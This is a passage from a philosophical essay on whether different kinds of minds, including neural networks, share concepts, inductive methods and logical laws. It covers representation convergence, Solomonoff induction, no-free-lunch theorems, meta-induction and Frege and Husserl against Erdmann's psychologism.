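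The philosopher Cameron Buckner has asked whether the useful patterns are real features of the world that humans cannot see, which scientists could study, or artefacts of the way a network processes pictures. An artefact can still be a good predictor. Lens flare, for example, comes from the camera's lens, but a photograph with lens flare was probably taken outdoors.

Testing on more photographs from the same collection can't settle Buckner's question, because they may all share the same artefact. A better test would use new cameras, new places and other kinds of learner. The 2023 results count against treating all non-robust features as discoveries about dogs and cats. But they don't show that every pattern people miss is an artefact. People once missed ultraviolet light, which is real. After reviewing the research, Freiesleben (2023) concluded in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation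 of Human Concepts* that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts.

### Whether different learners come to agree

If some concepts fit the world better than others, learners with different histories should come to share them as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed something like this for neural networks in 2024, calling it the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure which items it represents with similar numbers. Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of reality.

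Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the usual measurements of similarity between networks, both of which make large networks look more alike than they are. First, larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, sometimes over 8,000, and when only about a thousand items are compared, even unrelated lists look somewhat similar. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Larger networks have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

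To correct for this, they used 1,024 pictures with captions and compared 204 pairs of networks, each with one vision network and one language network. They shuffled the captions so that the items no longer matched, and measured the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows how high a score chance alone can produce. They took the score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed as the new zero:

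corrected score = (raw score − chance threshold) ÷ (1 − chance threshold)

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 gives a corrected score of 0.20. Any raw score below the threshold counts as 0. For the best match between layers, they shuffled first and then picked the best match again, so that the correction also accounted for that selection.

The correction affected some measures much more than others. Scores on linear CKA, which compares the whole arrangement of items in two networks, correlated at 0.86 with the language network's capability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours in one network are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Two unrelated networks would share only about 1 per cent of neighbours by chance.

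More capable networks are more alike in which things they place as close neighbours, but the evidence that their overall arrangements are also more alike mostly disappears. Even the distances between neighbours do not match. Gröger and colleagues call their claim about shared neighbours the "Aristotelian" hypothesis and say that it refines the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim because two networks with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

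This is still disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that counting shared neighbours both looks at small groups and ignores distances, so the results alone don't show which of these explains the contrast between the two kinds of measure. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), four studies with different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

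Even perfect agreement between these networks would leave its cause uncertain. They learn from photographs that people chose to take and captions that people chose to write, so they may be converging on the world or on what humans find worth recording. They could also agree on features that humans don't recognise. An alteration that fools one classifier often fools another trained separately, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed this to both having learnt the same non-robust features.

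### Natural abstractions

The AI researcher John Wentworth has suggested why different minds might learn the same concepts. A litre of air contains more than 10,000 billion billion molecules, all moving differently. To predict how hard the air will push on a piston, someone can ignore nearly all of that detail and use the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. Collisions scramble the rest before it can make any predictable difference to the piston. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that most of the world works this way, so that only a small summary of what happens in one place matters far away, and that a wide range of minds will learn roughly the same summaries, including many that humans already use.

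If he is right, there is an argument against "grue" that doesn't depend on human language or ancestry. An emerald's colour depends on its crystal structure and on traces of elements such as chromium, which also affect many other things about the stone. The date when someone first examined it affects very little. A mind with limited memory would therefore benefit more from remembering the chromium than the date. A grue-speaker could rewrite chemistry so that "chromium" also switched its meaning in 2040, but she would then have to do the same for light, lenses and much else. This makes "grue" harder to keep, though it doesn't refute her. Marvin Minsky had earlier made a related argument that humans and aliens would share some ideas because any mind has limited time and memory.

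The agreement about neighbours fits the natural abstraction hypothesis but is not yet good evidence for it, since the networks might agree only because they learn from human data. A better test would compare learners with different sensors and different tasks. What counts as a good summary also depends on what a mind needs to predict. Temperature is enough to predict what the piston will do, but not where one particular molecule will go.

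### Concepts that humans may not have

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) considers the opposite possibility, that a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. The paper calls these "xeno-representations". The term excludes ideas that people haven't thought of but could understand once explained, as well as odd combinations of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid.

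They support the proposal with a counting argument. At any moment a model is in some internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Any way of dividing the possible states into two groups defines a property, which one group has and the other lacks. The argument treats the number of possible states as infinite. People describe properties in finite strings of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a numbered list. We can then choose a different state for each description and define a new property that each chosen state has exactly when its description doesn't apply to it. The new property differs from every description on at least one state, so some properties can't be captured by any finite description.

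Real computers have a finite number of states, so one could describe any property by listing the states that have it, though the list might be hopelessly long. A system with only 300 states has 2³⁰⁰ properties, about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and almost none of them has a short description.

The mathematics is right, but very little about trained models follows from it. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary divisions that the model never uses. The same argument applies to the states of a human brain or the positions of a pointer on a dial, and it doesn't show that a dial has alien concepts. A trained model also can't use any property that has no finite description, because its program and stored numbers together are a finite description of everything it computes. That description may not help a person understand the model, but this is a problem about human understanding, and counting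 properties can't settle it. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that only experiments can show whether trained models contain xeno-representations.

Geometry doesn't settle it either. If a model represents both love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as lists of numbers, there is a point halfway between them, just as there is a number halfway between two telephone numbers, which may be unassigned. The halfway point matters only if the model does something systematic with it.

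Their point about how researchers search is more persuasive. Many methods for studying a model's internal states start with a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and look for something that matches it. These methods will mostly find familiar concepts, much as the man with the two-inch net found only large fish. So finding familiar concepts this way is weak evidence that models contain no others, though it isn't evidence that they do.

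The test that Pierucci and colleagues propose starts from the model instead. Researchers would look for an internal pattern that meets three conditions:

- It turns up reliably across many different inputs.
- Changing it changes what the model does in a specific way, when random changes of the same size do not.
- The best human descriptions of it stay vague or keep changing, while the pattern itself stays stable.

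To guard against coincidence, researchers would look for candidate patterns in one set of data and test them in another. In an imagined example, a single pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a surprising cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "Something upsets an expectation" roughly describes all four. If researchers used that description to predict which new inputs would activate the pattern, and were repeatedly wrong, the model might be using a more exact distinction than theirs. All the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

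The third condition is the hardest to establish, because a failure to describe something may only show that nobody has found the right words yet. Human concepts can change, as Quine's account of science makes clear. A pattern that meets all three conditions one year might fail the third the next, once somebody has learnt to recognise it.

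## Whether one way of learning from experience is right for every mind

Two foragers may have the same evidence, agree to sort mushrooms by colour, and still disagree about what to expect from the next white mushroom after eating twenty safe ones. If one expects it to be poisonous, the other will think he is reasoning badly. To show that he is, she needs a rule for learning from experience that is right for him as well as for her.

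### Hume's problem

David Hume argued in 1739 that nobody can give a reason for trusting any such rule. In one of his examples, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread always has. According to the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, a justification would have to be either a proof from reason alone or an appeal to experience. No proof can rule out that the next loaf will be poisonous, because there is no contradiction in supposing it. An appeal to experience would point out that predictions like this one have usually come true, but past success is evidence of future success only if the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption that needs justifying.

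Hume thought people expect bread to nourish them because of custom, a natural instinct that no argument can produce or prevent. He didn't suggest that they should stop making predictions, or that they could. This makes it harder to compare minds, because if human induction rests on instinct, another creature could have a different instinct, and Hume's argument would count equally against both.

### No free lunch

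Suppose each of three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, is either safe or poisonous. A forager has tried A and B and has to guess about C. There are eight possible functions, or ways to label each kind "safe" or "poisonous". The table compares two rules for guessing. The copier guesses that C is like A and B if those two are alike, and otherwise guesses "safe". The reverser always guesses the opposite of the copier.

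| Function | A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Copier's guess | Reverser's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe: right | poisonous: wrong |
| 2 | safe | safe | poisonous | safe: wrong | poisonous: right |
| 3 | safe | poisonous | safe | safe: right | poisonous: wrong |
| 4 | safe | poisonous | poisonous | safe: wrong | poisonous: right |
| 5 | poisonous | safe | safe | safe: right | poisonous: wrong |
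| 6 | poisonous | safe | poisonous | safe: wrong | poisonous: right |
| 7 | poisonous | poisonous | safe | poisonous: wrong | safe: right |
| 8 | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | poisonous: right | safe: wrong |

Every rule for guessing C is right for four of the eight functions. Whatever the forager has learnt about A and B, exactly two functions fit it, and they give C different values, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. If all eight functions are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, so copying the past works no better than tossing a coin.

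Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a similar example with predictions over time. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on the earlier ones. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right every time in exactly one history, makes one mistake in three histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every time in the remaining one.

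David Wolpert, who proved the best-known theorems of this kind in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the same pessimism to science. It argues that if two scientists use different methods to choose a hypothesis, we have no reason independent of experience to prefer one's hypothesis to the other's.

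### What the equal weighting assumes

About a million functions can label twenty kinds of mushroom as safe or poisonous. A forager who has found nineteen kinds safe is left with only two functions, and if those are equally likely, the twentieth kind has a 50 per cent chance of being poisonous. She has learnt nothing about it from the first nineteen, because giving every function the same weight amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss decided the label of each kind.

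Other weights give other results. Suppose the forager with three kinds of mushroom gives 1/4 to each of the two functions on which all three are alike, and 1/12 to each of the other six. Once she has found A and B safe, only two functions remain, one with weight 1/4 on which C is safe and one with weight 1/12 on which it isn't, so she should be 75 per cent confident that C is safe. On these weights the copier is right two-thirds of the time and the reverser one-third.

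Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers such weights must justify them, because somebody else could choose weights that favour the reverser. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify his own equal weights. They argue that equal weights are not neutral, because they include the strong assumption that nobody can learn anything, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe's regularities to be drawn by lottery. They still accept a weaker result that needs no weights. Any rule for making predictions from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well.

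So no rule of that kind is best everywhere. But many standard methods do not use data alone. They also need a model, for example a list of candidate hypotheses, and they can be better or worse at using whatever list they have. One such method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the candidate that made the fewest mistakes on the examples so far. If there are F candidates and n examples, its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

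√(ln F ÷ 2n)

With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 examples, this is about 6 percentage points. A learner that picked the candidate with the most mistakes would approach the worst one on the list just as reliably. Two minds that start with the same list therefore have a way to test which method is better that doesn't depend on what either is used to.

The bound requires the examples and the future cases to be independent random draws from the same source. Hume would have recognised this as an assumption that the future resembles the past. The bound also doesn't help anyone choose the list. A mind could use a further procedure to choose it, but *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that this procedure would involve a choice of its own, which would raise the same problem again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a full justification leads back to Hume's problem, but they deny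 that the theorems make it any worse.

### Solomonoff induction

One way to avoid choosing a list is to put everything on it. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives some weight to every computer program. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, called x, and choose a reference machine, which is a computer that can run any program. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s too. The prior probability of x is

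M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, the chance of producing it with ten coin tosses. Shorter programs get more weight. The sum of the weights leaves out programs that only add unread digits to a shorter one, so it never exceeds 1.

Suppose a learner has seen 010101. On her machine, a 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 01 three times and then only 1s. The first program has 64 times the weight of the second. If no other programs fitted, she would give a 64/65 chance, or about 98 per cent, that the next digit is 0. When the digit arrives, she updates by Bayes' rule.

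If a program generates the observations, the number of mistakes she makes is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. She doesn't have to know what kind of pattern to expect. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore presents Solomonoff's method as evidence that general learning is possible, provided the world has some structure.

Program length depends on the machine, however. The program for "grue" is longer than the one for "green" on an ordinary computer, but shorter on a machine with "grue" and "bleen" built in.

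There is a limit to how much this matters. If machine B can run a translator of c bits that lets it use programs written for machine A, then every program for A becomes a program for B that is c bits longer. So for any observations x,

M on B ≥ 2^(−c) × M on A

A second translator gives a similar bound in the other direction. The two priors can therefore differ by a large factor, but the factor does not grow as observations come in.

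An example shows how large a difference of 100 bits is. Two minds watch a coin land heads again and again, and each considers two hypotheses, that the coin is two-headed and that it is fair. (In an equivalent version of Solomonoff's prior, the programs calculate probabilities, so the fair-coin hypothesis has a program too.) For Mind A, the two programs are equally long. For Mind B, the program for the two-headed coin is 100 bits longer, so the starting odds against that hypothesis are 2^100 to 1, or more than 10^30 to 1. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each heads doubles the odds in its favour, which is one bit of evidence.

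| Heads in a row | Mind A's odds on a two-headed coin | Mind B's odds on a two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2^100 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 to 2^90 |
| 100 | 2^100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 110 | 2^110 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

Mind B needs 100 more tosses to become as confident as Mind A, which might take ten minutes. With weaker evidence, where each observation is only 1.1 times as likely on one hypothesis as on the other, the same 100 bits would take about 730 observations.

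The mathematics doesn't limit the difference to 100 bits, though. If it were a billion bits, a short-lived creature would die before its evidence outweighed its starting point. And if two hypotheses make the same predictions until 2040, no observation before then will bring the minds closer to agreeing on which is right. The same test applies to any two Solomonoff learners, but for any given amount of evidence, some choices of machines would leave them disagreeing.

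### Learners that act

The learners discussed so far only observe. A mind that also acts has a worse problem, because its starting point affects which evidence it gets. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad reference machine can make AIXI perform badly forever.

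They gave the agent what they called a dogmatic prior. Such a prior can be built for any policy the agent could follow, such as a way of predicting digits that gets every third one right. It gives a high probability to a world in which any departure from the policy brings zero reward for ever. The agent therefore keeps to the policy, and as long as it does, a world with the punishment looks exactly like a world without it, so the agent never finds out that the punishment isn't real. If each correct digit earns one point, the agent averages a third of a point, while someone who guessed at random would average half. The agent will depart from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it, and how little depends on the prior.

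The machine that produces this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if the threshold is 1 per cent of the maximum reward, a translator of about 7 bits is enough for it to run the ordinary machine's programs. A learner that only made predictions could overcome a 7-bit difference almost at once, but the agent may never recover. Leike and Hutter also constructed an "indifference" prior, which makes every possible course of action seem equally good to an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps.

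Knowing which reference machines are natural would help, but nobody has found a way to tell. Requiring a machine to have short translators to and from a standard machine still leaves someone to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another remedy is to make the agent explore, which protects it from dogma. But an agent that explores enough to be sure of learning will sometimes do things it has good reason to think are disastrous.

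A person brought up to believe that brown mushrooms kill is in a similar position, except that she can watch somebody else eat one.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Even for a learner that only makes predictions, Solomonoff's method has the serious drawback that no computer can carry it out. This is because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and there is no general way to find out which ones do. An argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 implies that any method as general as this must have the same drawback.

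Suppose a computer could imitate a learner that gives a probability for the next digit in a sequence being 1. For any such learner, we can construct a sequence in which the next digit is 0 whenever the learner gives 1 a probability above 50 per cent, and 1 otherwise. A computer can produce this sequence because it can work out what the learner will predict. Yet however long the learner watches, it never gives a probability above 50 per cent to the digit that comes next.

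For example, one well-known rule estimates the chance that the next digit is a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two.

| Digits so far | Learner's probability for 1 | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The sequence is 101010 and so on, a pattern that even a child could spot. A cleverer learner could look for alternation, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that this learner fails to predict. So every computable learner fails on some computable sequence that another computable learner would predict perfectly.

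Putnam thought that scientists avoid this because they test hypotheses that people propose, rather than calculating predictions from data alone. They keep the first hypothesis that fits, and eventually accept any true one that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg replies in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that this moves the difficulty to the source of the proposals. No computer could list all the computable hypotheses without also listing programs that never finish running, so a source that supplied all of those hypotheses and nothing else would be uncomputable. A Bayesian with access to that source could do equally well. If a computer could imitate human thought, there are also patterns that humanity would never learn.

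Idealising the learner doesn't get round the argument. A computer can at least approximate Solomonoff's M(x) from below, by running more and more programs and adding the weights of those that print x. But to predict the next digit it must divide one sum by another, and the result can fall when the denominator grows, so the approximations don't rise steadily towards the answer. Sterkenburg shows that if they did, Putnam's construction would again produce a sequence on which the method failed. Allowing even less computable methods doesn't help, because the construction works for each wider class in turn. CWI's *Sterkenburg argues universal method of prediction is impossible*, a summary from the Dutch institute where he worked, adds that he also rejected the popular use of Solomonoff's theory as a proof that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

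The same standard applies to all the learners in Putnam's result, because they are all trying to predict the next digit and anybody can count their mistakes. But the result means that two minds might each succeed where the other fails, and that no computable mind could succeed in every case where at least one of them does.

### When learners with different priors come to agree

Minds might still come to agree without starting from the same rule. The first onlooker at the coin toss was 50 per cent confident that the coin was two-headed, and the second only 1 per cent. After ten heads in a row, their confidence rises to 99.9 and 91 per cent, and after twenty, both are above 99.9 per cent. But someone who began at zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero.

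David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Suppose Ann and Ben see the same evidence and update by Bayes' rule. If Ann gives some probability to everything that Ben gives some probability to, Ben should be certain that her predictions will get closer and closer to his. If the reverse is also true, each should be certain that their predictions will converge.

In the simplest case, Ann treats Ben's whole way of predicting as one of her hypotheses and gives it a weight w. Score each prediction by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a lower score is better. Then Ann's total score can never exceed Ben's by more than

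−ln w

This holds for every possible sequence of events, however long. If she gives his method a weight of 1/1,000, her total loss can exceed his by at most 6.9, about the loss from guessing ten coin tosses at 50 per cent each. Sterkenburg uses the same bound to explain the appeal of Solomonoff's prior, which gives some weight to every computable way of predicting.

Two people can fail to agree even when neither seems stubborn. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is exactly fair, while Ann spreads her confidence evenly over all possible biases, so no exact value has positive probability. After thousands of tosses, they will nearly agree about the next one. But Ben will still be certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly half, and Ann will still be certain that it is not.

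Two people can also agree and both be wrong. If they consider only coins with a fixed bias, and the tosses happen to alternate between heads and tails, they will both settle on a 50 per cent chance of heads and never notice the pattern. The theorem also puts no limit on how long they may take to agree.

For minds of very different kinds, the important question is whether each gives any weight to the other's way of predicting. Two idealised Solomonoff learners do, because each one's machine can run the other's programs. Real minds might not, since by Putnam's argument no computable prior gives weight to every computable way of predicting. A mind might therefore meet another whose method it gives no weight, simply because it never considered that method.

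### Betting on whatever has worked

Hans Reichenbach accepted in 1938 that Hume was right and looked for a weaker kind of justification. A doctor may not know whether an operation will save a patient, but has good reason to operate if nothing else could. Similarly, Reichenbach argued, if the frequency of an event settles to some value in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually find it. But many other rules would find it too, and a reliable fortune-teller might do better sooner.

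The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has developed this into a more convincing proposal, which he calls meta-induction. A meta-inductivist looks at the track records of all the prediction methods she has access to, including fortune-tellers, and predicts a weighted average of their forecasts in which more successful methods count for more. Her guarantee comes from a branch of machine learning that studies prediction with expert advice. For n rounds and m methods, one version of the strategy ensures that

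her total error − the best method's total error ≤ √((n ln m) ÷ 2)

The difference on the left is her "regret". The bound requires the following:

- She has a fixed, finite number of methods, and knows in advance how many rounds there will be.
- She sees every method's forecast before she makes her own, and learns the outcome afterwards.
- The error in each round lies between 0 and 1, and averaging several forecasts never produces a larger error than the average of their errors. The distance between a forecast and the outcome has this property.

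No condition restricts the events themselves. They need not be regular or random, and a demon who wanted to mislead her could choose them.

For example, suppose she has three ways to forecast rain over 100 days. If a method gives rain a 90 per cent chance and it rains, its error is 0.1. In this version of the strategy each weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the method's total error so far and η = √(8 ln m ÷ n), which is about 0.3 here. Before the last day, the totals and weights might be:

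| Method | Total error so far | Weight | Forecast for the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project recent weather | 20 | 98.8% | 90% chance of rain |
| Consult an almanac | 35 | 1.2% | 20% |
| Interpret dreams | 50 | 0.01% | 0% |

Her forecast is the weighted average, about 89 per cent. Over the 100 days her total error cannot exceed the best method's by more than √((100 × ln 3) ÷ 2), which is about 7.4, or 0.074 a day. Over 10,000 days the bound would be 74, or 0.0074 a day. Schurz's own weights differ slightly, and depend on how far each method has outperformed the meta-inductivist.

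It matters that she can average, because if she had to answer "rain" or "dry" outright, the demon could use Putnam's trick to make her wrong every day. One of the two methods "always say rain" and "always say dry" would be right at least half the time, so her regret would grow by at least half a point a day on average.

### What meta-induction leaves open

She is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best method available to her, though even that method may do badly. Schurz (2020) acknowledges in *Meta-Induction* that in a world hostile to induction, induction may be only the "best of a bad lot". But the guarantee is still an answer of a kind to Hume, because it can be proved without assuming anything about whether the future will resemble the past.

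The word "accessible" makes the result relative to a mind. Two meta-inductivists with different methods available can both follow the strategy perfectly and still make very different forecasts, and neither is protected against missing a method that only the other knows. They can remove this difference, however, because a person can add a method to her collection without understanding it, as long as she sees its forecasts in time and can score them. In the long run, she could do as well as an alien forecaster without knowing how it thinks.

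The collection must also be finite. If infinitely many methods are treated equally, ln m is infinite and the bound is useless. Meta-induction also doesn't remove Goodman's problem. A method that projects "green" and one that projects "grue" will have identical records until 2040, so someone who has only these two will give the first emerald she examines after that a 50 per cent chance of being green, though she will soon learn which method to follow.

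Schurz also wants to justify ordinary induction, such as the inference from past sunrises to the next one. He argues that ordinary inductive methods have the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist has reason to favour them. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, treats the proposal as a refinement of Reichenbach's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the argument justifies only following the meta-inductive strategy. At most, the meta-inductivist has reason to copy ordinary induction for one more step, while its weight is large enough for her forecast to match its own, and she would switch if dreams began to work tomorrow. *Crossing Levels* likewise finds no convincing way to transfer the justification from meta-induction to ordinary induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, has since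 extended his account from single predictions to general laws.

Even if the critics are right, the strategy comes closer than anything else discussed here to a rule that every mind has reason to follow. A mind using it records how well each method has predicted and gives more weight to those that have done better. Anyone who wants accurate forecasts and can meet the conditions does almost as well with this strategy as with any other available method.

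### Induction without universal rules

The philosopher John Norton thinks that the search for a universal rule was a mistake. He often quotes John Stuart Mill's question of why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a general claim, when in other cases a vast number are not. Marie Curie had only tiny amounts of radium chloride, but she was confident about the form of its crystals in general. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus warned against concluding, from any number of observations, that every animal moves its lower jaw when it chews, because he believed that the crocodile moves its upper one.

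On Norton's account, Curie's inference was good because samples of the same compound generally crystallise in the same way. No similar fact covers the jaws of all animals. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton argues that facts about each domain justify every good induction, and that there are no universal rules for Hume's argument to undermine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also stress local assumptions, but they keep general methods that take those assumptions as an input. Norton rejects even Bayes' rule as a universal logic. In *There are no universal rules for induction*, Norton (2010) describes physical systems for which the laws of physics allow more than one future but give the possible outcomes no probabilities. A Bayesian who assigned probabilities to those outcomes would be adding something the physics does not support.

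One objection is that Curie needed a reason to believe the fact about crystals. She or somebody else must have reached it by induction, which would depend on a further fact, and so on. Norton accepts this but denies that the chain must lead to ever more general facts until there are none left. In a mature science, results about crystals, atoms and chemical reactions support one another in many ways. Scientists get started by adopting some hypotheses provisionally, and must later find evidence for them or give them up. Norton argues that circles of support are harmless unless they produce contradictions or leave the answer open, and in those cases scientists make adjustments.

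Some critics think that an endless regress leaves the sceptic's case as strong as a circle did, and others doubt that Norton has done without general rules. Another difficulty is that two minds that adopted different provisional hypotheses might build different webs, each of them coherent. Norton would reply that further evidence will show which web is wrong. The history of science gives this some support, but only from the work of human scientists.

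If Norton is right, whether an induction is good depends little on who makes it. He treats inductive support as a relation between statements that holds whatever anyone thinks, much as Harman treated implication. If a human and an alien chemist studied the same crystals, the same facts would determine which of their inductions were good, even if their instincts were nothing alike. Beings in an ocean under ice might need to learn in other ways, but so would a human who went to live there. Norton's claim is only about induction, which he contrasts with deductive logic.

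## Whether a mind could think by different laws of logic

In the 1890s the German philosopher Benno Erdmann argued that the laws of logic are necessary only for minds like ours. Suppose a coin landed heads or tails, and it did not land heads. Almost everyone concludes that it landed tails. If another kind of mind understood and believed both premises but concluded that the coin had not landed tails, Erdmann's view would leave people with no right to call that mind mistaken.

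### The argument from what people cannot conceive

Nobody can picture a single toss on which a coin both did and did not land heads. Many philosophers since Aristotle had taken this as a sign that the law of non-contradiction, which rules out a statement and its denial both being true, holds always and everywhere. Erdmann thought it showed only what human thinking is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) gives his inference roughly as follows:

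1. People cannot conceive of a different logic.
2. The limits of what people can conceive are limits of the human mind.
3. So logic is relative to the human mind.

This is a form of psychologism, the view that the laws of logic rest on facts about how minds think. John Stuart Mill had held something similar, tracing the law of non-contradiction to the experience that belief and disbelief exclude each other. German philosophers argued fiercely about such views between about 1890 and 1914. Kusch, in *Psychologism, History of*, reports that critics accused more than 130 philosophers of psychologism, while experimental psychologists were taking a growing share of philosophy chairs.

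Erdmann defended his view again in 1907. He argued that human thinking had developed out of simpler forms, so it might develop further and come to need other norms. He saw no reason to expect this, but he didn't think anyone could rule it out.

Erdmann's inference has a gap, because people can fail to conceive of something for more than one reason. Husserl (2001), in *Logical Investigations*, first published in German in 1900, wrote that most people cannot follow the theory of Abelian functions, an advanced branch of mathematics, without about five years of study. He added that the mathematics of angels might take a human a thousand years, in which case no human would ever grasp it. That would be a limit of the human mind, and the angels' theorems could still be true. But people can see that nothing could be a round square because they understand the words. Erdmann's inference works only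 if the coin that did and did not land heads is like the angels' mathematics, and it seems much more like the round square.

Jack Meiland, who defended much of Erdmann's view in the 1970s, found another difficulty. If human logic marks the limits of what humans can think, then a different logic is unthinkable for them, and it's hard to see how Erdmann could have come to believe that one was possible. Remmel Nunn answered by comparing people to a computer that checks its own results with a program containing a faulty rule. The computer will never detect the fault, because every check uses the same rule. People can understand this about the computer, so by analogy they can suppose the same about themselves, even if they can't say what the other logic would be.

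Nunn's comparison shows how human logic might be wrong in a way that humans could never notice. This differs from Erdmann's conclusion, which would require the computer's rule to be correct for the computer and incorrect for its designers. Anyone who calls the rule faulty is judging it by a standard that the computer fails to meet.

### Being true and being taken to be true

In the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the logician Gottlob Frege attacked Erdmann for identifying truth with general agreement. Frege argued that being true is different from being taken to be true. A psychologist might find out exactly when people accept an argument, but this wouldn't settle whether the argument was valid, just as a survey of people's beliefs about the Moon wouldn't settle how far away it is.

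Frege thought the phrase "law of thought" caused much of the confusion, because a law can either describe what happens or prescribe what someone should do. On his account, a law of logic describes how things are without mentioning minds, for example that everything is identical with itself. It also prescribes, because anyone who wants to believe what is true should not believe anything that conflicts with it. Psychological laws describe how people do think, and Frege saw no way to derive from them a standard for judging whether people think well.

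Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and lead them to opposite results. Broadview Press' *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) describes these beings as a tribe that might deny that 2 + 1 = 3, or that "A and B" implies A. Erdmann would have to accept that one set of laws holds for the tribe and another for everybody else. Frege said he would call such thinking "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". He admitted that logic can't prove its most basic laws from anything more basic, but he thought that the human inability to reject them doesn't prove them either, since it is a fact about humans.

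Husserl tried to show that Erdmann's position was absurd, not just false. The position implied that the same judgement could be true for humans and false for another species, so Husserl asked what the other species would mean by "true".

- If they mean what we mean, then the law of non-contradiction applies to their judgements too, because it is part of what "true" and "false" mean. A judgement that is false is not true, whoever makes it.
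- If they mean something else, there is no conflict. They might use "proposition" as their word for trees, and then our laws about propositions would not hold of what they call propositions, but nobody would have found a new logic.

Husserl also thought Erdmann had confused the act of judging with what is judged. When a person judges that 2 × 2 = 4, her act of judging happens at a certain time and has causes in her brain, but the truth that 2 × 2 = 4 doesn't happen at any time or have causes. So the fact that her act depends on what kind of creature she is gives no reason to think that the truth does too.

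He accepted that species might have access to different truths, and that angels might calculate by methods no human could use. In the terms used here, these are differences in evidence, concepts and procedure. But he denied that the angels could have different theorems about the same numbers.

### The charge of begging the question

Some of Husserl's contemporaries thought he had assumed what he set out to prove. In a 1901 review, Paul Natorp pointed out that Husserl had refuted relativism only for readers who already accepted the objectivity of logic, which relativists deny. The philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal later made a similar criticism, summarizing Husserl's argument as the claim that it is contradictory to deny that truth is absolute because truth is absolute.

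Meiland showed how a relativist could avoid the contradiction by treating "true-for-humans" as a single expression that does not contain plain "true". A judgement can then be true-for-humans and false-for-Martians without breaking the law of non-contradiction, just as it can be noon in London and midnight in Auckland. Meiland also answered Husserl's objection that the laws of logic are not about minds. The laws of planetary motion are not about gravity, but they hold because of it. The laws of logic could likewise hold for humans because of human nature without being about it.

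I think most readers of the exchange would agree that the charge is fair if Husserl's aim was to force a relativist to give in. He admitted that he could not do this with someone who relativised truth to each individual. But the relativist's escape creates a problem, which another of Husserl's critics, Wilhelm Jerusalem, revealed by accident in 1905. Jerusalem argued that if two species are organised in completely different ways, they never make the same judgement, so no judgement can be true for one and false for the other. This protects the relativist from contradicting herself, but it also means that the two species never disagree. If the Martians' judgement about the coin is not the human one, they have different concepts, and the human argument about the coin is unaffected.

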